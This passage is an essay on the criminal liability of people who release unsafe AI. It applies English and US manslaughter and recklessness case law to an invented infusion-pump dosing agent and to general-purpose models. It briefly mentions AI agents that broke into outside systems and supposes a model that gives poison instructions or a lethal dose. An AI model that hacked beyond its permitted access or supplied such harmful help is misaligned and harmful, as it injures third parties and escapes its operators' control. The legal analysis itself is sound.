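# Criminal liability of executives and engineers who release dangerously unsafe AI

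## How a person in a company can be convicted for a dangerous product

When a product kills someone, the usual legal consequence is a claim for money against the company that made it. The state can also bring a criminal case, in which the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the sentence can be prison. Prosecutors have brought such cases against sellers of contaminated food, managers of mines, and engineers who helped a carmaker cheat emissions tests. It is much less clear whether they could do so against the people who decide to release a dangerous AI system. In autumn 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself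 as well as producing text. The developer builds it, and the operator runs or supervises it in use.

### The infusion-pump example

In an invented case, a firm sells hospitals an AI agent that sets doses on infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. A nurse supervises each pump. Before the release, an engineer had the agent set 10,000 test doses, and it made a dangerous error in 3 of them. The head of safety asked for a delay, but the chief executive released the agent on time. Two patients then died of wrong doses.

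Three errors in 10,000 is a rate of 0.03 per cent. If the agent errs as often in hospitals as it did in testing, the chance of at least one dangerous error in its first 10,000 real doses is 1 − 0.9997^10,000, or about 95 per cent.

### The company and the people in it

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and directors, and it can commit crimes. Companies and other organisations were convicted more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a summary of reform options by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Many of the convictions were for breaches of environmental or trading rules. A convicted company can generally only be fined, and its conviction does not by itself allow a court to imprison anyone who works there.

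Most serious crimes require a state of mind, and a company has no mind, so lawyers need a rule for treating some person's state of mind as the company's. Under the US rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employee's crime counts as the company's if the employee committed it in the course of the job and meant to benefit the firm. English law was much narrower for a long time. Prosecutors had to prove the guilty state of mind in someone who was the company's "directing mind and will", normally a board member. In a case against Barclays, the courts found that even the managing director and the finance director acting together might not qualify if they lacked authority for what they did. This made small firms easier to convict than large ones, where directors are further from the work.

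Parliament has since greatly widened the English rule. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the "actual or apparent" scope of their authority (O'Melveny, *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The section took effect on 29 June 2026. Having reasonable compliance procedures is not a defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026).

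All of these rules hold a company responsible for what its people do. If the engineer at the pump firm committed a crime for the firm's benefit, an American court could convict the firm of it, but that would not make the chief executive guilty of anything. A prosecutor would have to prove a separate case against the chief executive.

Many British statutes make it easier to convict individuals. When a company commits an offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too. Some of these statutes also cover a director whose neglect led to the offence. The prosecutor must prove the consent, connivance or neglect as well as the company's guilt. The Law Commission thought that too many statutes included neglect, because this allows a court to convict a director of an offence that requires dishonesty, for example, when the director was not dishonest and someone else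 committed the act. It concluded that neglect should be enough only where the offence itself is one of negligence or strict liability.

An organisation can behave badly as a whole even when no individual in it has a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an AI company that builds a product that helps criminals, although its leaders intend no crime. Its proposed remedy comes from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing would then count as reckless. The Law Commission had earlier considered liability based on corporate culture and called it "interesting and potentially promising", but declined to recommend it for wholesale reform. This approach would also convict only the company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that each developer inside the firm would then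 take responsibility for the harm, which seems optimistic, because a fine on the employer affects an engineer only indirectly.

### What the prosecutor has to prove

The elements of a crime are what the prosecutor must prove. For a crime such as manslaughter, they are conduct, causation and mens rea (a guilty state of mind).

The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) explains that conduct can be an act or an omission. Releasing the agent is an act. If the head of safety lost the argument and then told neither the hospitals nor the regulator, that is an omission, which is generally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to act. American states have a general power to create crimes, while Congress needs a specific basis in the Constitution, such as its power over interstate commerce, so most criminal law is state law. A state prosecutor would probably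 bring any homicide charge over the two patients, and the available offences would depend on the state in which they died.

Causation means a clear link between the wrongful act and the harm. According to EBSCO's reference article *Criminal law*, liability attaches to the proximate cause. In practice, the prosecutor must show that the victim would not have died without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was close enough to the death to count as its legal cause. The first looks easy to show against the chief executive, since without the release a nurse would have set these doses by hand. The second is harder, because a hospital chose to buy the agent and a nurse was watching the pump. A defence lawyer would argue that the nurse's failure to catch the dose killed the patient. Even the first is hard to show against the engineer, because an agent of this kind learns much of its behaviour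 from data, and the fatal dose may not trace back to any line of code that a person wrote.

Most of the argument is about mens rea, or a guilty mind. Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* that American courts presume a federal crime requires at least enough of a guilty mind to separate wrongful from innocent conduct.

### From intent to strict liability

Federal law has no uniform definitions of mental states. Judges often borrow from the Model Penal Code, an influential draft code by the American Law Institute, which ranks mental states by how blameworthy they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a patron and a glass in a crowded rooftop restaurant. The right-hand column below applies the ranking to the pumps.

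| State of mind | The glass on the rooftop | The chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (intent) | Throws the glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit | Releases the agent in order to harm patients |
| Knowledge | Drops it on a crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone, though that is not the aim | Is practically certain that the release will kill |
| Recklessness | Leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of deaths and releases anyway |
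| Negligence | Leaves it on the ledge without noticing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Fails to notice a risk that a reasonable chief executive would have noticed |
| Strict liability | No example given | Releases an unlawfully unsafe device; what they knew or intended about its safety is irrelevant |

Nobody at the pump firm wanted patients to die, so purpose is ruled out. Knowledge is harder to rule out, because a dangerous error is practically certain given enough doses, and the chief executive could have worked that out. But almost any product made at scale is statistically certain to harm someone. Any large carmaker can be equally sure that some of its cars will kill people, and prosecutors do not treat the sale of cars as homicide.

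The pump case differs from the car case, if at all, in whether the risk was justifiable, which is part of the definition of recklessness. That depends on how often nurses make the same kind of error when they set the pumps by hand, a figure the example doesn't include. If they make 10 errors in 10,000, the agent is safer and the release is easy to defend. If they make 1 in 10,000, the chief executive tripled the danger to meet a deadline.

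Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person was aware of the risk, and past incidents can help to prove that awareness. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents broke into outside systems could say it did not know they might. After several such incidents, in Kajunju's view, a repeat is at least "knowing". This is probably too strong, because being aware that an agent can do something is not the same as being practically certain that it will. On the Model Penal Code's scale, repeated incidents look more like evidence of recklessness. In the case of the pumps, the argument would apply mostly to the second death, and only if the firm had learned of the first in time.

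A rule that depends on awareness can also make executives harder to convict when their firm tests less. Suppose the agent's true rate of dangerous errors is 3 in 10,000 and the firm had stopped testing after 1,000 runs. It would have had a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous errors. In that case, the head of safety would have had none to report, and the chief executive would have been harder to convict of recklessness for releasing the same agent.

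*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know when they rely on AI, classifies deliberately avoiding a process that would reveal the truth as wilful blindness, consciously disregarding a known risk as recklessness, and failing to build the means of discovering a system's flaws as negligence. It also argues that skipping even minimal checks, such as testing how a system performs on data unlike its training data, would be some evidence of a gross departure from the norms of the field.

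English law also recognizes gross negligence, which covers people who fall so far below reasonable care that the failure deserves punishment, even if they did not notice the risk. An executive who never looked at the test results could therefore be convicted in England but might not be in a state that requires recklessness.

### Four routes to a personal conviction

Homicide is the obvious charge after a death. Short of murder, it usually means manslaughter or, in many American states, a lesser offence of negligent homicide. The English version most relevant to products and workplaces is gross negligence manslaughter, which means causing death by a grossly negligent breach of a duty of care. Many American states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers recklessly exposing others to death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. In principle, a prosecutor could bring that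 charge on the day of the release, without arguing about what the nurse did later, but would still have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk.

Regulatory offences need far less proof. Many are public welfare offences, which protect the public from dangerous goods or activities, and many of those are strict liability offences. The Congressional Research Service gives explosives and toxic substances as examples and explains the reasoning that people who handle such dangerous things should expect regulation. In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine extends some of these offences to individuals. A court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even if the officer took no part in it and did not know of it. Infusion pumps, as medical devices, already fall under rules of this kind. A general-purpose chatbot may not, and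 the doctrine does not apply where there is no regulatory offence.

A person can also commit a crime by making false statements about a product or hiding facts about it. Suppose the pump firm had told the regulator that its tests found no dangerous errors. Whoever made that statement, knowing it was false, might be guilty even if no patient was ever harmed, and the prosecutor would not have to prove causation or show that the risk was unjustifiable. Some statutes make such cases easier to bring by requiring a named person to certify, in a signed statement, that the firm complies with a rule, and by punishing false certifications. Because this approach punishes only deception, it would not apply to a chief executive who disclosed the test results and released the agent anyway.

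Finally, a legislature can create offences specifically for senior managers. The British provisions on consent, connivance and neglect are one example. A legislature can also place a safety duty on the holder of a particular post, so that prosecutors know from the start whose conduct to examine. This addresses a problem in large firms, where a decision to release a product may pass through many meetings without any one person being clearly responsible for it.

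### The possible defendants

Four people in the pump case might face a charge. The chief executive decided to release the pump, and the request for a delay is evidence of what they knew. That evidence is stronger if the request came with the test results than if it only asked for more time. The head of safety understood the danger best and tried to stop the release, but whether asking once was enough depends on the duties of the post.

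The engineer's liability depends largely on whether the test report stated the 3 errors plainly and whether anyone rewrote it as it went up to management. The nurse had no part in the release and may never have heard of the tests, but was the last person who could have stopped the pump.

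## The Lyme Bay canoe deaths: gross negligence manslaughter

On 22 March 1993 eight sixth-formers, their teacher and two instructors set out from Lyme Regis, on the south coast of England, to paddle two miles across the bay to Charmouth. Most of the school party had first sat in a canoe the day before, when they practised in a swimming pool. The wind blew them out to sea, the canoes sank and four of the teenagers died. The group left at about 10.15am on a trip that should have taken less than two hours, but the manager of their activity centre did not call the coastguard until 3.07pm, according to Tes' *Fatal catalogue of 'simple errors'*.

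The centre belonged to a small company, OLL Ltd, whose managing director was Peter Kite. Nine months earlier two instructors, Joy Cawthorne and Richard Retallick, had resigned after five weeks there. They complained that the centre had no flares, tow-ropes or first-aid kits, and warned Kite in writing that unless he took a careful look at safety he might have to explain "why someone's son or daughter is not coming home".

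In December 1994 a jury convicted Kite and OLL of manslaughter by a majority of 10 to 1 (Midgley, 1994, *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths*). The judge sent Kite to prison for three years and fined the company £60,000. The Law Gazette noted that no English court had convicted a company of manslaughter before. The jury could not agree about Joseph Stoddart, who managed the centre day to day, and the prosecution did not seek a retrial.

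Kite had told the jury that he felt no personal responsibility. *Negligence that ended in deaths* (Dore, 1994) reports the judge's reply that Kite could have kept the children safe through rules, qualified staff or his own supervision of the centre, and that he "must have known what was required". A managing director could therefore be guilty of manslaughter without having been at the scene. The instructors' letter greatly helped the prosecution because it proved that Kite knew of the danger.

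The Court of Appeal upheld Kite's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. The judges had heard that the longest earlier sentence in a similar case was 21 months, according to The Herald's *Canoe tragedy manager has sentence cut*.

Sentences are now much longer. The maximum is life, and the Sentencing Council's guideline has four levels of culpability, with starting points of 2, 4, 8 and 12 years and an overall range of 1 to 18. *R v Nerys Bethan Lloyd* (2026) concerned a paddleboarding guide who led a group down a flooded river and over a weir she had not told them about, and four people died. The sentencing judge took 7 years as the sentence for one death, raised it to 15 for four, and reduced it to 10 because Lloyd had pleaded guilty. Another six months for a health and safety offence brought the total to ten and a half years, which the Court of Appeal refused to reopen in June 2026.

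### Small firms and large ones

Lloyd was the owner and sole director of her company, according to Moore Barlow's *Paddle board tragedy prompts broader safety questions*. In *R v Zaman*, a restaurant owner was jailed for six years after a customer with a peanut allergy died. The sentencing judge found that he had used peanut-based ingredients to cut costs, according to Gough Square Chambers. Most of the company bosses whom English juries have convicted of gross negligence manslaughter ran small businesses like these.

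The best-known failed prosecution involved a large company. In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. Managers on shore had dismissed captains' requests for a light that would show whether the doors were shut. Prosecutors charged the operating company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge stopped the trial and directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped the case against the other two.

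The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But under the "directing mind" rule the prosecution needed one senior person who was personally guilty, and the failures on the ferry were spread over many people. The Law Gazette describes the obstacle as a rule against the "aggregation of fault", which means that the failings of several directors cannot be added together to make the company guilty. The OLL prosecution did not face this obstacle, because only Kite and Stoddart managed the company.

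Parliament changed this for companies in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if its senior management played a substantial part in that breach. Jurors can consider the failures of several managers together. But the Act does not make it easier to convict the managers themselves. The penalties are fines and orders to remedy or publicise the failure, and under section 18 no individual can be guilty of assisting or encouraging the offence. A prosecutor who wants to imprison a director must still prove gross negligence manslaughter against that director, as in 1994. A large AI developer, where one team trains a model, another tests it and a committee approves the release, resembles the ferry company much more than it resembles OLL.

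### What the prosecution must prove

The modern test comes from *R v Adomako*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1994. Adomako, an anaesthetist, missed obvious signs that his patient had stopped breathing after an oxygen tube came loose during an eye operation. The Lords rejected his lawyers' argument that this kind of manslaughter should require recklessness, and upheld his conviction. A later judgment, *R v Misra* (2004), sets out these facts and is available from The National Archives.

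Later courts have divided the offence into five elements:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently breached it.
3. A reasonably prudent person would have foreseen that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
5. The breach was so bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

The duty of care is the same as in a civil negligence claim. In general, a person must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they can foresee injuring, but how much care is reasonable depends on the circumstances. In *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019), the Court of Appeal gave the example of restaurants, which must serve everyone food that is generally safe and may have to take extra care with a customer who has declared an allergy. A person breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position.

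Manslaughter differs most from a claim for damages in its third element. *Misra* confirmed that the foreseeable risk must be of death, not just serious injury. The risk must also exist in fact because, in the words of *Kuddus*, "you cannot foresee something that does not exist".

The victim in *Kuddus* was Megan Lee, a 15-year-old who ordered a takeaway meal online. Her friend typed "Nuts, prawns" in the comments box, but the food contained peanut, and Megan died. Mohammed Kuddus was the firm's sole director and cooked part of the order. His lawyers argued that doctors had thought Megan's allergy mild, so there had been no serious risk to her. The Court of Appeal rejected this because the relevant risk is to the class of people to whom the defendant owes the duty, in this case customers with nut allergies.

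Kuddus won his appeal on another ground. A colleague had seen the note about nuts, but nobody had shown that Kuddus had. According to the case summary in Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas*, the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury, in effect, to treat the colleague's knowledge as Kuddus's own. So a director was not taken to know what his colleague knew, even in a takeaway where he was working in the kitchen. This considerably protects the top executives of a company with thousands of employees.

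To prove causation, the prosecution must show that the breach contributed more than negligibly to the death. This can be very hard when the breach was a failure to act. Ceon Broughton supplied drugs to his girlfriend and did not get medical help when she fell ill. According to medical evidence, she would have had a 90 per cent chance of survival if he had. The Court of Appeal still quashed his conviction in 2020, because the 10 per cent chance that she would have died anyway left room for reasonable doubt (Rasiah, 2024, *Causation in homicide*).

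Finally, the negligence must be gross. Judges tell jurors that even very serious mistakes are not enough, and that they should convict only if the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad".

### The objection that the test is circular

In *Adomako* the senior judge, Lord Mackay, said the jury had to decide whether the defendant's conduct was so bad that it amounted to a crime. Critics objected that this is circular, because someone who wants to know in advance what is criminal learns only that it is whatever a jury later considers criminal. Lord Mackay admitted "an element of circularity" but did not think it fatal.

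Two hospital doctors, Misra and Srivastava, raised the objection ten years later. They had failed to recognise a severe infection in a man recovering from a knee operation, and he died. Their lawyers relied on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal offences to be clearly defined. They argued that the offence had no fixed definition if jurors could decide for themselves what counted as a crime.

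The Court of Appeal answered that jurors decide only whether the negligence was gross, not whether it was also a crime. If it was gross, and the other elements are present, the law makes it a crime. Judges mention criminality to jurors to tell them that ordinary negligence is not enough. The court added that juries routinely apply standards of this kind, for example when they decide whether someone acted dishonestly or drove dangerously.

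This answers the logical objection better than the practical one. The court accepted that a lawyer could tell a client the principle beforehand but not the verdict. That may be tolerable in medicine, because doctors largely agree on what competent treatment is. One expert in *Misra* said he would have considered failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed the infection. Experts at an AI executive's trial would agree much less about how much testing is enough, so jurors would have to rely more on their own sense of what is outrageous.

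### Rose: the danger that an examination would have shown

In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist at a Boots shop in Ipswich, gave a seven-year-old boy, Vincent Barker, a routine eye test. Photographs that an assistant had just taken of the backs of his eyes showed a swollen optic nerve. Any competent optometrist would have referred him to hospital urgently, but Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later Vincent died of a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a two-year suspended sentence. These facts come from the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017).

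The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the trial judge had told jurors to consider what a competent optometrist would have known after examining Vincent properly. The jurors should have considered only what such an optometrist would have known at the moment of the breach, without that examination. At that moment Rose was seeing an apparently healthy boy who had come for a check-up. His record card mentioned a few headaches over Christmas, which had since gone.

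A competent optometrist would have realised that without a proper examination something deadly might go unnoticed, but the Law Gazette's report of the case explains that such a possibility is not a serious and obvious risk of death. The outcome might have been different if Vincent had arrived with symptoms suggesting a life-threatening condition. CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal* reports that the judges did not excuse Rose's negligence, which they called "a matter for her regulator", and that the regulator later suspended her. AOP's *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017) reported that prosecutors tried and failed to take the case to the Supreme Court.

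Oddly, an optometrist who looks at the photographs, sees the swelling and forgets to refer the child may be guilty of manslaughter, while one who never looks is not. The title of Mullock's (2018) commentary, *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, describes the problem well. But if jurors could treat defendants as knowing everything they would have learned from a careful check, the requirement of foresight would mean very little, and almost any death that followed a missed check could become manslaughter.

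*Rose* was a medical case, but the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) pointed out that the same law applies to health and safety cases. Andrew Winterton, a director of a construction firm who also managed its building site, soon relied on *Rose* in the Court of Appeal (*Winterton v R*, 2018). A trench about two metres deep, with vertical, unsupported sides, had collapsed and killed a labourer. Winterton said he had never seen the trench in that state, but he visited the site every day and had to walk past it.

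The judges upheld Winterton's conviction, for which he was serving four years. Rose could have discovered the danger only by examining her patient, whereas anyone who looked at the trench could see that it would collapse sooner or later. Winterton had either seen this or failed to notice an obvious danger.

### A developer who skips a safety test

Suppose the pump firm had released its dosing agent without running the 10,000 test doses. Under *Rose*, the prosecution could not rely on the 3 errors that the tests would have found. The chief executive's lawyer would argue that, like Rose, the client knew only that a test might have revealed something dangerous.

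The prosecutor would compare the dosing agent to the trench. Nobody needs a test to know that a wrong dose from an infusion pump can kill, or that untested software makes mistakes. An optometrist can expect nearly all children who come for a routine eye test to be healthy, but a firm has no comparable reason to trust an untested dosing agent. The prosecutor probably has the stronger argument. It would be much weaker if the firm had run the usual tests and got good results, but left out one specialised test that would have exposed a fault with a rare combination of drugs, because those facts would be close to *Rose*.

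The case is harder when the defendant has not read the results. The photographs of Vincent's eyes were already on the shop's computer when Rose tested him, but the court did not hold the swelling they showed against her. By the same reasoning, a court might not treat a chief executive who never opened the engineer's report as knowing what was in it. Gross negligence is supposed to cover people who do not notice a risk, but after *Rose* it covers fewer of them than the definition suggests.

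This defence has limits. The judges in *Winterton* treated "wilful blindness" as an alternative to actual knowledge, so deliberately leaving the report unopened would be legally risky. The head of safety's request for a delay is also a warning sign, and there was no such sign when Vincent came for his eye test.

### The infusion pumps

In the original example the firm did run the tests. It clearly owed a duty of care to patients connected to its pumps, but it is less clear whether the chief executive personally owed one. In *Kuddus* nobody disputed that the director shared his company's duty, and the Court of Appeal warned that it was not confirming this approach. Prosecutors would stress that the chief executive made the decision to release. To show a breach, they would need evidence that a reasonable executive would have waited, which again depends largely on the nurses' own error rate.

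The figures matter most in assessing the risk of death. A patient who receives 20 doses has about a 0.6 per cent chance of at least one dangerous error, and not every dangerous error kills. A defence lawyer would call that remote, and the courts have said that a remote possibility is not a serious risk. The prosecutor would reply that the chance of at least one dangerous error over 10,000 doses was about 95 per cent. *Kuddus* helps the prosecutor a little, because its test concerns the class of patients rather than the individual who died. But the judges spoke of the risk to "members of that class", which could still mean the risk to each one. None of these cases settles whether a small risk to each person counts as serious when a product reaches enough people.

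Causation is easier to prove against the chief executive than against the head of safety. The release put the agent into use in hospitals, and a nurse's failure to catch the wrong dose would not necessarily break the chain of causation, since more than one person can contribute significantly to a death. The head of safety's possible breach is a failure to warn, so after *Broughton* jurors would have to be sure that a warning would have saved the patients. They would have to acquit if there was a realistic chance that the hospitals would have used the agent anyway.

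Jurors would then have to decide whether the chief executive's conduct was gross. Kite sent beginners out to sea without flares, on a trip that the judge said common sense should have prohibited. The chief executive released a product that set 9,997 of 10,000 test doses without a dangerous error. Many jurors could think the release was careless but not truly exceptionally bad. A conviction seems plausible if the head of safety had warned the chief executive in writing that each of the 3 errors could have killed someone, since Cawthorne and Retallick in effect gave Kite the same warning. It seems unlikely if the chief executive had heard only that the team wanted more time.

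### A general-purpose model

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose AI model, and months later a user follows the model's instructions to make a poison and kills several people who had never used the model. English negligence law does not usually hold one person responsible for harm that another inflicts deliberately, though there are exceptions, such as when the defendant had control over the wrongdoer. It would also be hard to identify a class of people, narrower than everyone, to which the company owed a duty.

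A breach might be easier to show if the company had published a safety policy and then ignored it. Foreseeability would depend on what its staff knew when they released the model. If testers had obtained a working recipe for the poison from the model, the risk was at least visible. If they had never tried, *Rose* would be a strong defence.

Causation would probably defeat the prosecution in any event. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug dealer was not guilty of manslaughter when an adult customer, knowing what he was doing, injected himself and died. Someone else's free and informed decision generally breaks the chain of causation, and a decision to poison people is a clear example. Jurors would also have to be sure that the poisoner could not have carried out the poisoning without the model.

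In an accident, no murderer breaks the chain of causation. A parent might ask the model how much medicine to give a child, for example, and the child might die because the answer is ten times too high. The child is still a stranger to the company, but children whose parents ask about medicines are a class that a developer can easily foresee. If the company's own tests had shown errors of this size and someone had told the chief executive, the case would be close to that of the pumps. The defence would still point to any warning the model gave to check the dose with a pharmacist, and to how rarely it made the mistake.

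## The Warner-Lambert explosion: recklessness and endangerment charges in the United States

English courts ask whether a risk of death was serious and obvious. After an explosion at Warner-Lambert's chewing-gum factory in New York, the judges also asked whether the managers should have foreseen what set it off.

Warner-Lambert's factory in Long Island City made a gum called Freshen-Up. Workers coated the gum by hand with magnesium stearate, a dry powder that stopped it sticking to the machines. In bulk the powder only smoulders, but a dense enough cloud of it can explode if ignited. In February 1976 the company's insurer inspected the factory, warned that the dust in the air had passed that density, and recommended an exhaust system and safer electrical equipment. The managers considered several remedies and decided to modify the machines so that they would eventually need no powder. Nine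 months later they had modified one machine, and the factory was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day.

At about 2.30am on 21 November, workers were sweeping and blowing settled dust off a machine when a small explosion went off at its base. A much larger one followed about two seconds later. The explosions injured more than 50 workers, six of whom died.

A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, indicted the company and four of its staff: the vice-president in charge of manufacturing, the director of safety and security, the plant manager and the plant engineer. Each faced six counts of manslaughter and six of criminally negligent homicide. In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed all the charges before trial.

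### Why the warning was not enough

New York based second-degree manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide on the *Model Penal Code*. The first means recklessly causing a death, and the second means causing one by failing to perceive the risk. For both, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and the defendant's behaviour must be a "gross deviation" from that of a reasonable person.

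The insurer's report was strong evidence that the managers knew of the danger. The court accepted that they knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk of explosion" and was willing to assume that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. It still dismissed the charges, because it found the evidence of what ignited the dust speculative and saw no proof that the managers foresaw or should have foreseen that cause. Prosecutors thought the most likely cause was a spark from metal parts breaking up inside the machine. One of their experts suggested instead that the liquid nitrogen used to cool the machine had condensed oxygen out of the air, and that a moving part had struck it.

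The prosecutors replied that it did not matter what ignited the explosive dust the managers had left in the air. In their view, the managers would have been guilty even if lightning or an intruder's match had set it off. The judges thought this would make the managers guarantors of safety until the last of the dust had gone. They compared the case with *People v. Kibbe*, in which robbers were guilty of murder after leaving a drunken man without his shoes or glasses beside an unlit highway in freezing weather, where a passing car killed him. The judges suggested that the result would have been different if a plane making an emergency landing had hit him, because the robbers could not reasonably have foreseen that.

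The comparison is not entirely convincing, because an aeroplane landing on a highway is a freak event, whereas sparks are common in factories and the insurer had recommended changes to the electrical equipment. But the prosecutors could say only that they had not ruled out an electrical spark, so they could not connect the deaths to the one trigger that someone had clearly foreseen.

New York courts have remained strict. In *People v. Roth*, a later explosion case, the majority again found the cause speculative and unforeseeable. The dissenting judge pointed out that a fire investigator was 99.9 per cent certain that the victim's high-pressure washer had caused the explosion.

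Massachusetts took the opposite view in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944). Barnett Welansky controlled the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where several emergency exits were locked, blocked or hidden from customers. In November 1942 a 16-year-old employee lit a match to see a light bulb, and an artificial palm tree caught fire. Many customers died behind doors that would not open. Welansky had been in hospital for 12 days, but the court upheld his conviction for manslaughter and his sentence of 12 to 15 years. It was enough that he had recklessly disregarded his customers' safety "in the event of fire from any cause", and prosecutors did not have to prove that he had caused the fire.

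Massachusetts also treats people as knowing of a danger if they know facts that would alert a reasonable person to it. Its courts later upheld Edmund Godin's manslaughter conviction over an explosion that killed three workers at a fireworks factory (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, *Commonwealth v. Godin*, 1977). According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Godin had received a warning about the large number of unfinished fireworks in storage and had done nothing.

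### A developer who cannot predict the failure

AI developers are often in a similar position to the Warner-Lambert managers. They may know from testing that a model sometimes behaves dangerously without knowing what triggers it. An executive's public warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic would help a New York prosecutor even less than those test results, because it is so broad and undifferentiated.

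The result would depend heavily on how precisely the court described the trigger. The robbers in *Kibbe* had to foresee that some car might come along, but not which one. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to foresee only that an agent would misread an instruction, not the exact wording that caused the error. If the court required more detail, almost no failure of a complex model would count as foreseeable.

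A developer would also probably find it harder to argue that the cause was speculative. The first explosion tore apart the machine that might have held evidence of its cause, whereas an AI agent usually leaves a log of what it received and what it did. The log would not show why the model responded as it did, but a defence lawyer who called that the missing cause would seem to be overreaching, because the judges in *Warner-Lambert* wanted to know what had ignited the dust and did not ask for a complete account of the chemistry.

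In Massachusetts, prosecutors could focus on the safeguard that the developer left out. If an agent controls machinery and has no emergency stop, its developer can easily predict that someone will need to stop the machine, even if the developer can't predict which command will go wrong. Similarly, locked exits are dangerous whatever starts the fire. This approach suits AI better than New York's because developers can often install a safeguard against a failure they can't explain.

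### Film Recovery: murder convictions for a visible danger

Film Recovery Systems, a company near Chicago, extracted silver from used X-ray film by soaking it in open vats of cyanide solution. The ventilation was poor, and workers suffered dizziness, headaches and vomiting. According to trial testimony, the managers had not told them they were working with cyanide. Time's *Working Them to Death* reported workers' evidence that management had skull-and-crossbones symbols scraped off cyanide drums. In February 1983 Stefan Golab, a 61-year-old Polish immigrant, collapsed at work and died after inhaling the fumes.

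Two years later a judge, without a jury, convicted the company's former president, its plant manager and a foreman of murder, and sentenced each to 25 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Executives Get 25 Years in Worker Death* reported that they were believed to be the first corporate officials in the United States convicted of murder over an employee's death at work. Under Illinois law at the time, a person committed murder by causing a death through acts that they knew created a "strong probability of death or great bodily harm", so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone wanted Golab to die.

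The Warner-Lambert managers knew about a danger that needed another event to trigger it, whereas normal operations at the Film Recovery plant produced poisonous fumes that were already making people ill.

An appeal court overturned the murder convictions in 1990. The trial judge had also convicted the three men of reckless conduct towards 14 other workers, and the company and an affiliate of involuntary manslaughter, which required recklessness. The appeal court held that the same behaviour could not be both knowing and reckless, because Illinois treated the two states of mind as mutually exclusive. Elliot Samuels, a defence lawyer, called the verdicts "irreconcilable", the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The court also overturned the companies' convictions, because it attributed the managers' state of mind to the companies. The judges thought the evidence was strong enough for a new trial,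 and the Illinois Supreme Court refused to review their decision, as the Deseret News' *Extradition threat still looms over Utahn* reported. The executives later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter, according to *Could you go to jail if a worker is killed or injured*.

The court reversed because the verdicts were inconsistent, so its decision does not rule out that executives can commit murder through the way they run a business. But few AI developers would resemble these managers. The closest match would be a company that kept a product in use while it was visibly injuring people, and hid the cause of the injuries from them.

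### Ford Pinto: only the company on trial

Golab was an employee, but an AI case would probably concern customers, as the Ford Pinto case did. On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in Indiana. The car burst into flames, killing Judy Ulrich, who was driving, along with her sister Lyn and their cousin Donna (WRTV, *1980*, 2020). Ford had recalled Pintos a month earlier, after questions about the safety of the fuel system. A grand jury indicted the company on three counts of reckless homicide under a 1977 state law that allowed criminal charges against corporations, according to the Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*.

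No executive or engineer was a defendant in the Ford Pinto case. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) points out that Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000, which was trivial for a large carmaker, and suggests that companies feared what the indictment might mean for executives in later cases.

During the trial, the judge said he had probably admitted evidence that he should have excluded, and then refused to admit several documents that the prosecutor considered crucial (The Christian Science Monitor, *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*). In March 1980, the jury acquitted Ford on all three counts. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), which drew on interviews with 22 participants and experts, concluded that the case had a lasting impact despite the acquittal.

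The jurors did not see all the prosecutor's evidence, so the acquittal does not settle whether a design decision can be reckless homicide. It also shows how much a product case can depend on internal documents. A prosecutor charging an AI company would need test reports and messages about the release, and would have to persuade a judge to admit them.

### Reckless endangerment

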